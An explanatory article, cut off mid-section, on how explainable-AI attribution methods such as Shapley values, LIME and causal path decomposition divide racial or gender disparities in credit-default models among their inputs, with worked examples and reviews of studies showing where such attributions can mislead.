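# Finding the inputs that drive bias in credit models with explainable AI, and how far the results can be trusted

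## Credit models, group disparities and the meaning of "driver"

A credit model is a formula that predicts how likely a borrower is to default, or fail to repay. Lenders use these models to decide whom to approve, how much to lend and at what price. Approval rates often differ between racial groups, or between men and women, and a lender that finds such a difference has legal and commercial reasons to ask where it comes from. With an old scorecard of a dozen variables, an analyst can read the weights and judge what might explain the difference. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of variables in ways that nobody can work out from the formula, so lenders, software vendors and researchers use explainable AI, a set of methods for describing what a complicated model does with its data. These methods commonly produce a ranked list of "drivers" of the difference. For example, the list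 might put credit-card utilisation (the share of their card limits that people currently owe) first and recent late payments second.

To build a credit model, an analyst takes the records of past borrowers, marks who defaulted, and runs a procedure to find the formula that best predicts those outcomes. Each variable in the formula is an input. Logistic regression, the traditional choice, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Gradient-boosted trees, a common machine-learning choice, add up the results of many small decision trees, so the effect of one input can depend on the values of others. Here, a score is the probability of default predicted by either kind of model, so lower is better, unlike most scores that consumers know. The lender uses scores to make decisions by picking a cutoff, for instance approving everyone below 15% and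 refusing the rest, and can change the cutoff without changing the model.

For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner and Spiess worked with the non-profit research group FinRegLab to build models of credit-card default from a national credit bureau's files. Their larger models had 652 inputs, and the training data covered 312,715 applicants. The outcome was missing for 142,033 of them, mainly because lenders had turned them down. Nearly all credit data has this gap, since nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

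### Measuring a disparity

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in scores, approvals or errors, whether or not it is justified. An example with ten invented applicants can show the two measures that US lenders use most. Five applicants belong to a comparison group and five to a protected group, whose members share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. The model, also invented, calculates an applicant's probability of default, in per cent, as 2 plus 0.2 times utilisation plus 4 for each late payment. The lender approves applicants whose predicted probability of default is below 15%.

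| Applicant | Group | Utilisation (%) | Late payments | Predicted default (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comparison | 10 | 0 | 4 | Approve |
| 2 | Comparison | 20 | 0 | 6 | Approve |
| 3 | Comparison | 30 | 1 | 12 | Approve |
| 4 | Comparison | 40 | 0 | 10 | Approve |
| 5 | Comparison | 50 | 2 | 20 | Refuse |
| 6 | Protected | 20 | 0 | 6 | Approve |
| 7 | Protected | 40 | 1 | 14 | Approve |
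| 8 | Protected | 50 | 0 | 12 | Approve |
| 9 | Protected | 60 | 1 | 18 | Refuse |
| 10 | Protected | 80 | 2 | 26 | Refuse |

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group. Here it is 60% divided by 80%, or 0.75. An AIR of 1 would mean parity. The standardised mean difference (SMD) uses scores instead of decisions. It is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. The averages here are 15.2% and 10.4%, and the standard deviation is about 6.6 points, so the SMD is 4.8 divided by 6.6, or 0.73. An SMD of 0 would mean parity.

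The AIR depends on the cutoff, but the SMD does not. For the same model and the same people, the AIR in the table drops to 0.50 with a cutoff of 13% and rises to 1 with a cutoff of 19%. Real models behave similarly. Blattner and Spiess set each model's cutoff so that the approved applicants would have a predicted default rate of 5%. Their logistic regression then had an AIR of 0.66 and their large neural network 0.81, yet the SMDs were almost the same, at 0.57 and 0.55. The cutoffs were 15% for the regression and 25% for the network, so the AIRs alone make the models look further apart than their scores are. Many lenders treat an AIR of 0.8 as the benchmark, some prefer 0.9, and the usual target for the SMD is closer to 0.2. All the models in the study look poor by these standards, but they had not had the fair-lending revision a lender would carry out before launch.

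Neither number is enough to determine whether a model is fair. Black Americans are substantially more likely than white Americans both to have a mortgage application refused and to default on a mortgage. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) applies six common definitions of fairness to the market, and its conclusion depends on which definition is used. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) argue that fair-lending analysis usually looks only at approval rates and prices, and so overlooks models that predict less accurately for some groups, which hurts the creditworthy members of those groups. The neural network with the respectable AIR of 0.81 is one such model. Given one applicant who defaults and one who does not, it was about five percentage points less likely to rank the pair correctly among Black and Hispanic applicants than among white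 ones.

### How a gap arises without race or sex in the model

Group membership is not one of the invented formula's two inputs. The gap arises because average utilisation is 50% in the protected group and 30% in the comparison group. Real credit files also differ between groups, which Blattner and Spiess attribute largely to past discrimination and its compounding effects. If default rates differ between groups, a model that predicts default well will need inputs that differ too. Advocacy groups also question the default records. They argue that if lenders charged minority borrowers more for the same risk, the extra cost pushed some of them into default, and a model trained on those defaults perpetuates the effect of the overcharge.

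An input, or a combination of inputs, can also act as a proxy for group membership. Combinations are harder to spot because each input may reveal nothing on its own. Suppose half of each group holds a store card and half has a credit file more than ten years old, so neither fact alone indicates an applicant's group. If the store-card holders in the protected group are exactly the people with newer files, and those in the comparison group are exactly the people with older ones, the two facts together identify every applicant's group. Boosted trees can use this pattern, but a plain logistic regression can't because it only adds inputs up.

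Economists call this triangulation, and Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) report consistent results in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*. They fitted a range of scoring models to data on retail borrowers and tested whether the gender gap in each was larger than chance would produce. Models that used gender as an input failed the test. Without gender, most models passed, but some of the highly non-linear ones still failed. The result also depended heavily on the settings an analyst chooses before training, so a lender's statement that it does not use gender is weak evidence that a particular model would pass.

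### Group labels that contain errors

Calculating AIR or SMD requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Outside mortgages, US lenders mostly don't know this because the rules bar them from collecting race and ethnicity (Hall et al., 2021, *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*). Small-business lending will become a second exception from 1 January 2028, when lenders must comply with new data-collection duties under a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule.

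Everyone else has to estimate the applicant's race. The standard method, which Blattner and Spiess also used, is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant's district is home to three in every 10,000 Black Americans and one in every 10,000 white Americans. The odds that the applicant is Black rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or a 75% chance. If the analyst then labels everyone with this profile as Black, one in four of those labels will be wrong.

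Random labelling errors make a gap between groups look smaller. If two large groups of equal size have the approval rates from the table, 80% and 60%, and a random fifth of each is assigned to the other group, the measured rates become 76% and 64%. The measured AIR is then 0.84 instead of the true 0.75, which puts the lender above the 0.8 benchmark. In practice, errors are unlikely to be random. A method that relies on addresses will more often mislabel people who live where few others of their group live, and their credit files may well be unusual for the group. The measured gap could therefore be too small or too large. Such errors can also make inputs that vary by neighbourhood look more closely tied to race than they are.

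### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US courts and regulators use two concepts of lending discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, including through a proxy that the lender uses on purpose. It does not require prejudice, as Hall and colleagues note. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Blattner and Spiess set out the three steps of a disparate-impact claim. First, the claimant shows that a practice causes the disproportionate harm. The lender then responds that the practice meets a legitimate business need, for example because an input helps predict default. The claimant can still win by showing that another practice would reasonably meet the same need with less harm. In credit modelling, this is usually a less discriminatory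 alternative (LDA), another model that serves the lender about as well with a smaller disparity. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) ended disparate-impact liability under the main federal statute on credit discrimination, but it survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes.

### Four questions in one

A "driver" of bias can mean an input that accounts for the score gap in a given model, one that acts as a proxy for group membership, one that would shrink the gap if the lender changed it, or one that lacks a business justification. In the ten-applicant example, whether utilisation is a driver has a different kind of answer under each meaning.

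Utilisation accounts for five-sixths of the 4.8-point gap in predicted default between the groups. Average utilisation is 20 points higher in the protected group, and each point adds 0.2 points of predicted default, for a total of 4.0. The remaining 0.8 points come from late payments, of which the protected group averages 0.2 more. The 4.0 is an attribution, a number that a method assigns to an input as its share of a prediction or of a disparity.

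Utilisation is a mediocre stand-in for group membership. An analyst guessing each applicant's group from utilisation alone, using the best possible cutoff, would get seven of the ten right, whereas coin flips would get about five. Postcode might predict group far better, but it contributes nothing to the gap because it has no weight in this model. Hurlin and colleagues found the same mismatch in real data, where some of the inputs behind the gender gap correlated strongly with gender or default and others only weakly with either. An attribution also does not test whether utilisation still predicts default among people of the same group. If utilisation does, its value to the lender does not come merely from sorting people by group. The legal use of "proxy" is narrower still. Under the CFPB's 2026 text, a neutral criterion counts only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending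 to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic.

Whether changing utilisation would shrink the gap depends on how the lender changes it. The lender could neutralise it by giving every applicant the same value and keeping the fitted model. With everyone at the average of 40%, the score gap falls from 4.8 points to 0.8, four out of five applicants in each group are approved, and the AIR is 1. Or the lender could delete utilisation and fit a new model. Suppose the files also record card balances, and all ten applicants have total card limits of $10,000. Balance then contains exactly the same information as utilisation, so the fitting procedure shifts the weight to balance, and the new model produces the same ten scores with the same AIR of 0.75. In real data, Hurlin and colleagues found that neutralising a single input could be enough to remove a gender gap, while Blattner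 and Spiess found that refitting without the named drivers did not make disparities significantly smaller.

Neutralising late payments lowers the AIR from 0.75 to 0.60, even though they account for 0.8 points of the gap in average scores, in the same direction as utilisation. When every applicant gets the average of 0.7 late payments, applicant 5 in the comparison group drops below the cutoff and gains approval, but nobody in the protected group does. An input can therefore add to the difference in average scores and still keep approval rates closer together at a given cutoff.

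Whether an input has a business justification depends on evidence from outside the formula. The usual analysis, as Blattner and Spiess describe it, is to identify the factor and check that it has a statistically significant relationship with creditworthiness and that the relationship makes intuitive sense. Utilisation would probably pass, since people close to their card limits have less room to absorb a bad month. It would then be a defensible input even though it accounts for the largest share of the gap, and the next step would be to consider alternatives, perhaps a transformed version of the input, much as lenders commonly use the ratio of debt to income instead of income alone. An input that accounts for a hundredth of the gap could fail the same analysis if nobody can explain why it should predict repayment.

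Analysts sometimes try to judge whether a gap between groups is justified by comparing similar applicants. Blattner and Spiess took the five inputs that mattered most to a model's predictions, split the applicants at the median of each, and compared the groups within the resulting 32 cells. Across their models, the gap in average predicted default shrank from 9–12 percentage points to 1–3. So applicants who look alike on those five inputs get similar scores whatever their group. But this comparison assumes that the five inputs are proper grounds for a score, and a lender who has to defend one of them will need separate evidence for it.

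## How tools divide a disparity among inputs

In the ten-applicant example, we could find utilisation's share of the score gap with one multiplication because a point of utilisation has the same weight for everyone. Boosted trees and neural networks have no such fixed weight, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. Most tools handle this by computing Shapley values, which follow a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In a credit model, the inputs are the players and the applicant's score is the amount to divide.

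### Attributions for one applicant

The tool adds the inputs one at a time, records how far the score moves at each step, and averages over every possible order of adding them. The attribution for input *i* is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *n* is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the score when the tool knows only the inputs in *S*, so the right-hand bracket is the change that *i* makes on joining them. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

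A model with 20 inputs needs 20 values to run, so the tool fills in the absent ones from reference data, often a sample of past applicants. To find v for utilisation alone, it keeps the applicant's own utilisation, copies everything else from a randomly chosen reference record, and runs the model. It repeats this with other records, and v is the average result. v is the average score in the reference data when no inputs are kept, and the applicant's actual score when all of them are. The attributions add up to the difference between these two scores.

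Suppose a model adds 10 points of predicted default for people who have both high utilisation and a recent late payment, and nothing for anyone else. An applicant has both, and the only reference record has neither. If we change the reference record's utilisation to the applicant's value first, the score doesn't move, and changing the late payment then adds all 10 points. In the opposite order, utilisation adds the 10. Averaging the two orders gives each input an attribution of 5. If the reference record instead has a late payment but low utilisation, utilisation adds 10 points in either order, so its attribution is 10 and the late payment's is 0. The attributions change even though the model and the applicant don't, so a reader can't interpret them without knowing the reference data.

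Tools also differ in how they draw values from the reference data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) describes the two main options. Filling in values at random attributes influence only to inputs the model uses, but it breaks the links between inputs and can create applicants who could not exist. Filling in values typical for people like the applicant keeps those links, but it can attribute influence to an input the model ignores because that input correlates with one the model uses. The choice matters most when inputs are closely correlated, as they often are in credit files.

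The number of sets of inputs doubles with every added input, from eight for three inputs to more than a million for 20. For models with hundreds of inputs, tools either sample the sets, which adds some random error, or use faster calculations designed for decision trees.

### From one score to a gap between groups

Lundberg, one of the creators of the SHAP software, extended the method to groups in 2020, and SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* demonstrates it on simulated loans. The derivation is short. An applicant's score equals the average reference score plus the applicant's attributions. Average this over the protected group, do the same for the comparison group, and subtract. The average reference score is the same for both groups and drops out, which leaves

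score gap = Σ [ mean φ(i) in the protected group − mean φ(i) in the comparison group ]

Each term in the sum is one input's share of the gap.

In an invented model, predicted default, in per cent, is 7 plus 0.20 for each point of utilisation, plus 4 for each delinquency (a seriously late payment), minus 0.05 for each month of credit history. Because the model is linear, each input's attribution with random filling-in is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average. If the two groups are the same size and the reference data includes everyone, the reference averages are 50% utilisation, 0.75 delinquencies and 100 months of credit history.

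| Input | Weight | Protected group mean | Comparison group mean | Mean attribution, protected | Mean attribution, comparison | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation (%) | 0.20 | 60 | 40 | +2 | −2 | 4 |
| Delinquencies | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Months of credit history | −0.05 | 80 | 120 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | | | | +4 | −4 | 8 |

The average predicted probability of default is 11% for the comparison group and 19% for the other group, and utilisation accounts for half of the 8-point gap. Credit history lowers everyone's predicted probability, but it widens the gap because it lowers the comparison group's more.

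Changing the reference data would shift the two attribution columns equally and leave the shares unchanged, but only if the model simply adds up its inputs. Suppose the model used the 10-point rule above, and everyone in the protected group had high utilisation and a late payment, while everyone in the comparison group had neither. The 10-point gap would split into 5 and 5 with the first reference record, and 10 and 0 with the second.

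The SHAP simulations cover 10,000 applicants whose true risk of default does not depend on sex. When the simulation understated women's incomes by up to $30,000, their predicted risk rose, and the attributions correctly identified reported income as the source. In another run, two planted errors pushed women's scores in opposite directions, so the overall gap disappeared, but the attributions still showed both errors.

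Errors in the default records are harder to trace. Under-recording women's defaults produced no gap when none of the inputs was related to sex. After the analyst added a shopping score that correlated with sex, a gap appeared, and the attributions assigned it to the shopping score, although that input contained no error. When the analyst also added sex to the model, the shopping score's share of the gap moved to sex, but the share assigned to a deliberately misreported job history did not move. A lender could add sex to a diagnostic copy of its model to distinguish errors in the default records from errors in the inputs.

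These conditions were easy for the method because each tree in the simulated model used a single input, so the inputs could not interact. Even so, the attributions would look the same if women's incomes really were lower, and only evidence from outside the model could show whether they were.

The simulations also measured scores in log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression and most boosted trees add up their inputs. One extra unit of log-odds raises a predicted default probability of 2% to about 5%, and one of 20% to about 40%. An input's share of a gap in log-odds can therefore differ from its share of the gap in predicted default probability, so an analyst has to say which gap the shares add up to.

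### Dividing a gap in approvals

Neither scale measures how much an input contributes to a difference in approval rates, because an input can move thousands of scores without moving anyone across the cutoff. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) solves this by applying the Shapley rule to the gap itself, with a new definition of v. For a set of inputs *S*, v(S) becomes the gap between the groups when applicants keep their own values for the inputs in *S* and take the rest from random reference records. This gap is zero when applicants keep none of their values, because both groups are then the same random mixture, and it equals the actual gap when they keep all of them.

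The ten applicants from the first example, with the 15% cutoff and all ten serving as reference data, give these average approval rates:

| Inputs kept at their true values | Comparison group approved | Protected group approved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Utilisation only | 82% | 56% | 26 |
| Late payments only | 72% | 66% | 6 |
| Both | 80% | 60% | 20 |

Utilisation adds 26 points to the approval gap if it goes in first and 14 if it goes in after late payments, so its share is the average, 20. Late payments add 6 points if they go in first and remove 6 if they go in after utilisation, so their share is zero, although they account for a sixth of the gap in average scores. The zero is the average of two opposite effects, so it doesn't mean that late payments have no effect on who gets approved.

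The same calculation works for a ratio. The AIR falls from 1 with neither input to 0.75 with both. Of that 0.25 fall, utilisation accounts for 0.24 and late payments for 0.01.

Begley and colleagues divide a gap in predicted probabilities. This gap equals the gap in approvals only if the lender approves each applicant at random with the predicted probability. To divide the gap in approvals, a lender that uses a cutoff has to replace the probability with the yes-or-no decision, as in the table. The method also works for other definitions of fairness, such as those that measure the gap only among applicants who went on to repay, or among those with similar incomes. The version for repayers has to leave out refused applicants because their outcomes are missing.

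They also tested whether a developer could hide a disparity. They trained a neural network on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for responding to sex. The share assigned to sex fell to zero, and the shares of marital status and relationship grew. But the two networks made the same prediction for over 98% of the test records, and the gap between men and women only shrank from 0.193 to 0.184. Since the shares must add up to the gap, a developer can't make the total look small without reducing the gap, but can still shift it from one input to another. A small share for any single input is therefore weak evidence that the model is fair.

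*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) applies the Shapley rule in two stages. It first divides a performance measure between the groups, then each group's part among the inputs. An input's contribution to the gap is the difference between its contributions to the two groups. The paper proves that dividing the gap directly would give the same answer, but the separate figures can help in choosing a remedy. If an input raises approvals in both groups, but raises men's more, weakening it narrows the gap by reducing approvals in both. If it raises men's approvals and lowers women's, weakening it raises women's approvals.

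Their example also uses census records, with a model that predicts high earnings from four inputs. The model correctly identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women. The gap was about 24 percentage points, or 0.482 on a scale where 1 is the 50% that random guessing would achieve. On that scale, age contributed 0.430, weekly hours 0.281 and education 0.067, while marital status narrowed the gap by 0.296. In the network that Begley and colleagues built on the same data, marital status was a major cause of the gap. The two studies used different models and inputs, and they also measured different gaps. Begley and colleagues divided the gap in predictions for everybody, while this example divided the gap in predictions only for people who really had high earnings.

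The two-stage method's significance tests found that education's contribution was not significantly different from zero. These tests treat the trained model as fixed, so they don't account for how retraining might change it. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also tried four other rules for dividing a total, all of which share some of the Shapley rule's mathematical properties. Under one of them, age's contribution nearly doubled to 0.817, and education's changed sign to −0.152. The Shapley rule is a reasonable convention, but the data do not establish that it is the correct one.

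### Importance, correlation and other shortcuts

A simpler method multiplies each input's importance to the model by its correlation with group membership. In the 8-point example, suppose the standard deviations are 30 points for utilisation, 1 for delinquencies and 60 months for credit history. Multiplying these by the weights gives importances of 6, 4 and 3. The correlations with group membership are 0.33, 0.25 and 0.33, so the products are 2, 1 and 1, half the shares of 4, 2 and 2. The products are always half the shares in a linear model with two groups of equal size. The correlation is then the difference between the group averages divided by twice the standard deviation, so the standard deviation cancels out.

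The recipe can go wrong with other models. Suppose a model reacts to utilisation only above 90%, and the same proportion of each group is above that level. Below it, the protected group has higher utilisation. The recipe flags utilisation because it is important to the model and correlates with the group, although it contributes nothing to the gap. If the analyst multiplies absolute values, the recipe also doesn't distinguish inputs that widen the gap from inputs that narrow it.

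Another version replaces the correlation with a second model, trained to predict group membership from the same inputs. The analyst measures each input's importance in both models and multiplies the two. This can catch combinations like the store card and the old credit file in the earlier example. A correlation would miss both inputs, but a group-prediction model with boosted trees could give both high importance. The product still doesn't show direction, or whether the credit model uses the inputs in the way that reveals the group. The credit model might use only the store card, which on its own has no connection with the group.

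LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is another way to get attributions for one applicant. It creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the credit model on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. The coefficients describe how the score responds to small changes around that applicant. An analyst can average LIME's attributions by group, as with Shapley values. But LIME's attributions don't have to add up to the score, so the differences between groups don't have to add up to the gap. Mougan Navarro also warns that LIME's explanations can be unstable because the copies are chosen randomly.

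To measure permutation importance, an analyst shuffles one input's values among all the applicants, reruns the model and records how much accuracy it loses. This shows which inputs help to predict default, but doesn't measure differences between groups. To do that, the analyst can record the change in the disparity instead. For the ten applicants, the approval table already contains the results. Shuffling utilisation reduces the gap from 20 points to 6 on average, and shuffling late payments increases it to 26. Together, the two effects make a net fall of 8 points rather than 20, because each shuffle leaves the other input in place.

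Leave-one-out means deleting an input, training a new model without it, and comparing the disparities. It comes closest to what a lender would do in practice, but it needs a new model for every input. It also gives misleading answers when inputs overlap. In the earlier example, it would give utilisation and card balance a share of zero each, even if together they accounted for five-sixths of the gap.

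*On Explaining Unfairness*, an overview by Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), reports that much of the research on explaining unfairness uses counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an applicant's data that would reverse the decision. A group's "burden" is the average size of that change among its refused applicants. If only utilisation can change, the refused applicant in the comparison group of ten needs to cut it by just over 25 points. The two in the protected group need to cut it by just over 15 and 55 points, an average of about 35. Burden adds useful detail to a refusal rate, but it only measures a disparity and does not divide it among inputs.

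### Following causal paths

None of these methods accounts for how one input affects another. Low income can lead to high utilisation, which then raises predicted default. An ordinary attribution assigns utilisation's effect on the score to utilisation itself, regardless of what caused the utilisation. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the gap among causal paths.

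The method needs a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It lists every route in the graph that can carry a statistical link between group membership and the prediction. For each input on these routes, it fits an equation that predicts the input from whatever comes just before it, and keeps the part of each applicant's value that the equation doesn't explain. To switch a route off, it sends a randomly chosen group label along that route and the true label along the others, then recalculates the inputs and the prediction. The Shapley rule averages the effect of switching on each route over all the orders in which the routes can be switched on. The calculation works for scores or for decisions with a cutoff.

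Pan and colleagues tried this on the health records of 14,704 Americans, with a model that predicted survival over 15 years. The largest part of the gap between white and non-white people, 0.0324, went directly from poverty and food-programme status to the prediction. Ordinary Shapley attribution gave a blood test for inflammation a share of 0.0099. The path method gave 0.0060 to the direct route through the test and 0.0031 to a route that went through poverty first, so about a third of the test's combined contribution came through poverty. A lender could use the same method to see how much of utilisation's share traces back to income.

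The contributions should in theory add up exactly to the gap, but on two other real datasets their sum missed it by 6% to 15% because the fitted equations were imperfect. An older path method missed by 23% to 66%. On simulated data with known answers, the new method was more accurate when relationships were non-linear, but it had the correct graph to work from. For real data, Pan and colleagues borrowed graphs from earlier studies or had an algorithm build one, which they corrected using domain knowledge. If an arrow is missing or points the wrong way, the contributions can be wrong even if they add up exactly to the gap. Drawing a defensible graph for several hundred credit-file inputs would be a major project.

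### Equal attributions without equal outcomes

Equal average attributions across groups guarantee equal average scores, because attributions add up to scores. But they are neither necessary nor sufficient for equal approval rates, so they are not a reliable sign that a model is fair.

Two groups can get the same decisions even when the average attributions of the inputs differ between them. Suppose a score adds two inputs. Everyone in one group has 3 on the first input and 1 on the second, and everyone in the other group has 1 and 3. They all score 4 and get the same decision because the differences in attribution cancel.

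Mougan Navarro gives a counterexample for the other direction. One yes-or-no input adds a point to the score and another subtracts one. Half of the first group has both inputs and half has neither, so everyone in it scores 0. Half of the second group has only the first input and scores +1, while the other half has only the second and scores −1. Each input is present for half of each group, and its attributions are distributed identically in both. But if the lender refuses everyone with a score above 0, it approves all of the first group and half of the second.

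Mougan Navarro responds by testing all the attributions jointly. The analyst computes every applicant's attributions and trains a second model, the "inspector", to predict group membership from them. If the inspector does better than chance on new applicants, the credit model fails the "equal treatment" test. The test measures the inspector's performance as the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. The credit score is the sum of the attributions, so if the full set is truly independent of group membership, the score is too, and the groups have equal approval rates at any cutoff.

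The main simulations used 10,000 records and three inputs, one of which correlated with the group. When the outcome depended on all three, inspectors using attributions, raw inputs or predictions all detected the unequal treatment, although the one using predictions was less sensitive. When the outcome did not depend on the group-related input, the inspector using raw inputs falsely detected unequal treatment, while the one using attributions correctly stayed near chance. Attributions from LIME gave similar results. The test can also find differences that don't show in the predictions. For a model of commuting times trained on US census data, an inspector could not separate Asian from Black workers using predictions alone (0.502), but partly could using attributions (0.677).

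A model can pass because the inspector is too simple to detect the group from the attributions. Many of the census tests used logistic regression as the inspector, which would score 0.5 on Mougan Navarro's counterexample because only the combination of the two attributions reveals the group. A more flexible inspector could identify the group from that combination.

The 8-point model would fail the test because the groups differ in utilisation, delinquencies and credit history, and the model uses all three. Most credit models would probably fail for the same reason. The 8-point model applies one formula to everyone, and its attributions differ between the groups because the applicants' data do. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) says that an inspector that beats chance proves the model treats the groups differently, but this is true only in the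 sense that the attributions differ. Failing the test does not by itself establish disparate treatment in the legal sense.

### Matching the recipe to the question

A lender needs one calculation to find what accounts for a gap and a different one to find what would reduce it.

| Recipe | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Group difference in Shapley attributions | Which inputs account for the score gap in this model |
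| Shapley division of the fairness measure, including the two-stage method | Which inputs account for a gap in approvals or errors |
| Group difference in LIME attributions | Roughly which inputs account for the score gap, with shares that may not add up |
| Causal-path decomposition | Which inputs account for the gap and by what route, if the graph is right |
| Importance combined with correlation, or with importance in a group-prediction model | Which inputs to investigate as possible proxies |
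| Equal-treatment test | Whether the inputs, as the model uses them, jointly reveal the group |
| Permutation, with the disparity as the measure | How the gap would change if the lender scrambled one input and kept the model |
| Leave-one-out | How the gap would change if the lender deleted one input and trained a new model |

None of these methods can show that an input has a business justification. Begley and colleagues come closest, by dividing the model's accuracy among the inputs as well as its disparity. In their census model, marital status contributed the most to accuracy and was also a major contributor to the gap between men and women. A lender who found the same pattern for utilisation would know that removing that input might reduce accuracy, but would still need separate evidence to justify using it.

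## What proofs and planted-bias experiments show attributions can miss

An attribution from a real credit model is hard to check because nobody knows the correct answer. Researchers therefore either prove what a method must do for a whole class of models, or build a case where they already know the answer and test whether the method finds it. Both kinds of evidence show that attributions can be arithmetically correct and still mislead someone who wants to know where a disparity comes from.

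### Two copies of one input

Suppose a lender has two records of each applicant's credit utilisation, x1 and x2, from different credit bureaus, and the two always match. Suppose also that the lender's model uses x1 as its score for predicted default and ignores x2. The protected group's average utilisation is 10 points higher, so its average score is also 10 points higher.

The split of the 10 points between x1 and x2 depends on which of the two filling-in rules described earlier the tool uses. With random, or independent, filling-in, changing x2 never moves the score, so x1 gets 10 and x2 gets 0. Conditional filling-in uses only records that match the applicant on the inputs already added. Since x1 can be worked out from x2, adding x2 first moves the expected score to its final value, and adding it second changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 5.

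Another developer could write a model that averages the two records, or one that doubles x1 and subtracts x2. Every applicant would get the same score and decision as before.

| Model | Independent filling-in (x1, x2) | Conditional filling-in (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |
| (x1 + x2) / 2 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 2x1 − x2 | 20, −10 | 5, 5 |

Independent filling-in shows how the formula behaves, even for impossible applicants, such as one whose two matching records disagree. Conditional filling-in describes how the scores relate to the data, so it can't show which record the model uses. Real inputs are rarely exact copies, but many are close, and chance in training can determine which of two similar inputs a model relies on more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of interchangeable, correlated inputs can match each model, stay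 the same after retraining and put every input in order all at once.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for independent filling-in. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, so an analyst finds out what one input does by setting it by hand and leaving the others alone. Conditional filling-in changes the others too, because it treats the hand-set value as something observed about a real person, so an input that the model ignores can receive credit. They also point out that SHAP was originally defined with conditional filling-in, but its software approximated this with independent filling-in. A model review that mentions only "SHAP values" therefore doesn't specify which rule the tool used.

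Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between independent and conditional filling-in a catch-22. Independent filling-in creates impossible applicants unlike any in the training data, and the model's predictions for them affect the attributions. For example, a model that uses debt, income and the ratio of the two would have to score people whose ratio contradicts their debt and income. Conditional filling-in avoids this, but it requires estimating how every set of inputs relates to the rest, which is a second modelling task with its own errors.

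Conditional attributions also depend on which inputs the analyst lists. The earlier model adds 10 points for high utilisation combined with a late payment. If the two are rare and unrelated, an applicant with both gets about 5 points for each. If the analyst lists a duplicate of the late-payment flag as a third input, utilisation's attribution rises to about 6.7, and the two flags get about 1.7 each. This happens because utilisation now completes the pair in two-thirds of the possible orders in which inputs can be added, instead of half. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a sensitive characteristic and an innocuous input that matches it perfectly. Two fairness audits of the same function would produce different attributions if one listed both inputs and the other listed only one.

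Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think both rules are legitimate and that the choice depends on the purpose. They recommend independent filling-in for a refused applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's score. They prefer conditional filling-in for research into how the world works, such as which genes affect a drug response. They tested the recommendation for applicants with a logistic regression trained on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution and reset up to ten of them, in that order, to the average. Predicted default fell much further with the independent ranking than with the conditional one. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model an input's independent attribution is exactly how much the score changes when the input returns to the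 average.

### What the choice means for proxies

If an attribution method fills in missing inputs independently of the known ones, it gives race or postcode zero attribution whenever the model doesn't use it. This is accurate, but it doesn't help a lender who suspects that another input is a proxy for race.

Conditional filling-in can give credit to a characteristic outside the model. Chen and colleagues suggest using this method to look for hidden dependence on a sensitive characteristic. They left body mass index out of a model of five-year mortality for 25,535 Americans, then listed it among the inputs to explain. It received credit because it correlated with inputs the model did use, and the other inputs' shares fell.

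This attribution can be uninformative about a credit disparity, though. Suppose a model reads only utilisation, and the analyst lists group membership as a second input. If the tool adds group membership first, the expected score moves from the overall average to the group's average. If it adds utilisation first, group membership changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives group membership exactly half of any score gap, or 4 points of an 8-point gap. It gets the same 4 points whether utilisation predicts default equally well within each group or predicts nothing beyond group membership. Because the attribution depends only on the size of the gap, the analyst still has to compare people within the same group to tell these cases apart.

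Chen and colleagues note that ordinary correlation analysis can also find stand-ins for a sensitive characteristic. Correlation analysis is simpler, and readers are less likely to mistake a correlation for a claim about which inputs the model uses.

### Inputs that cancel noise

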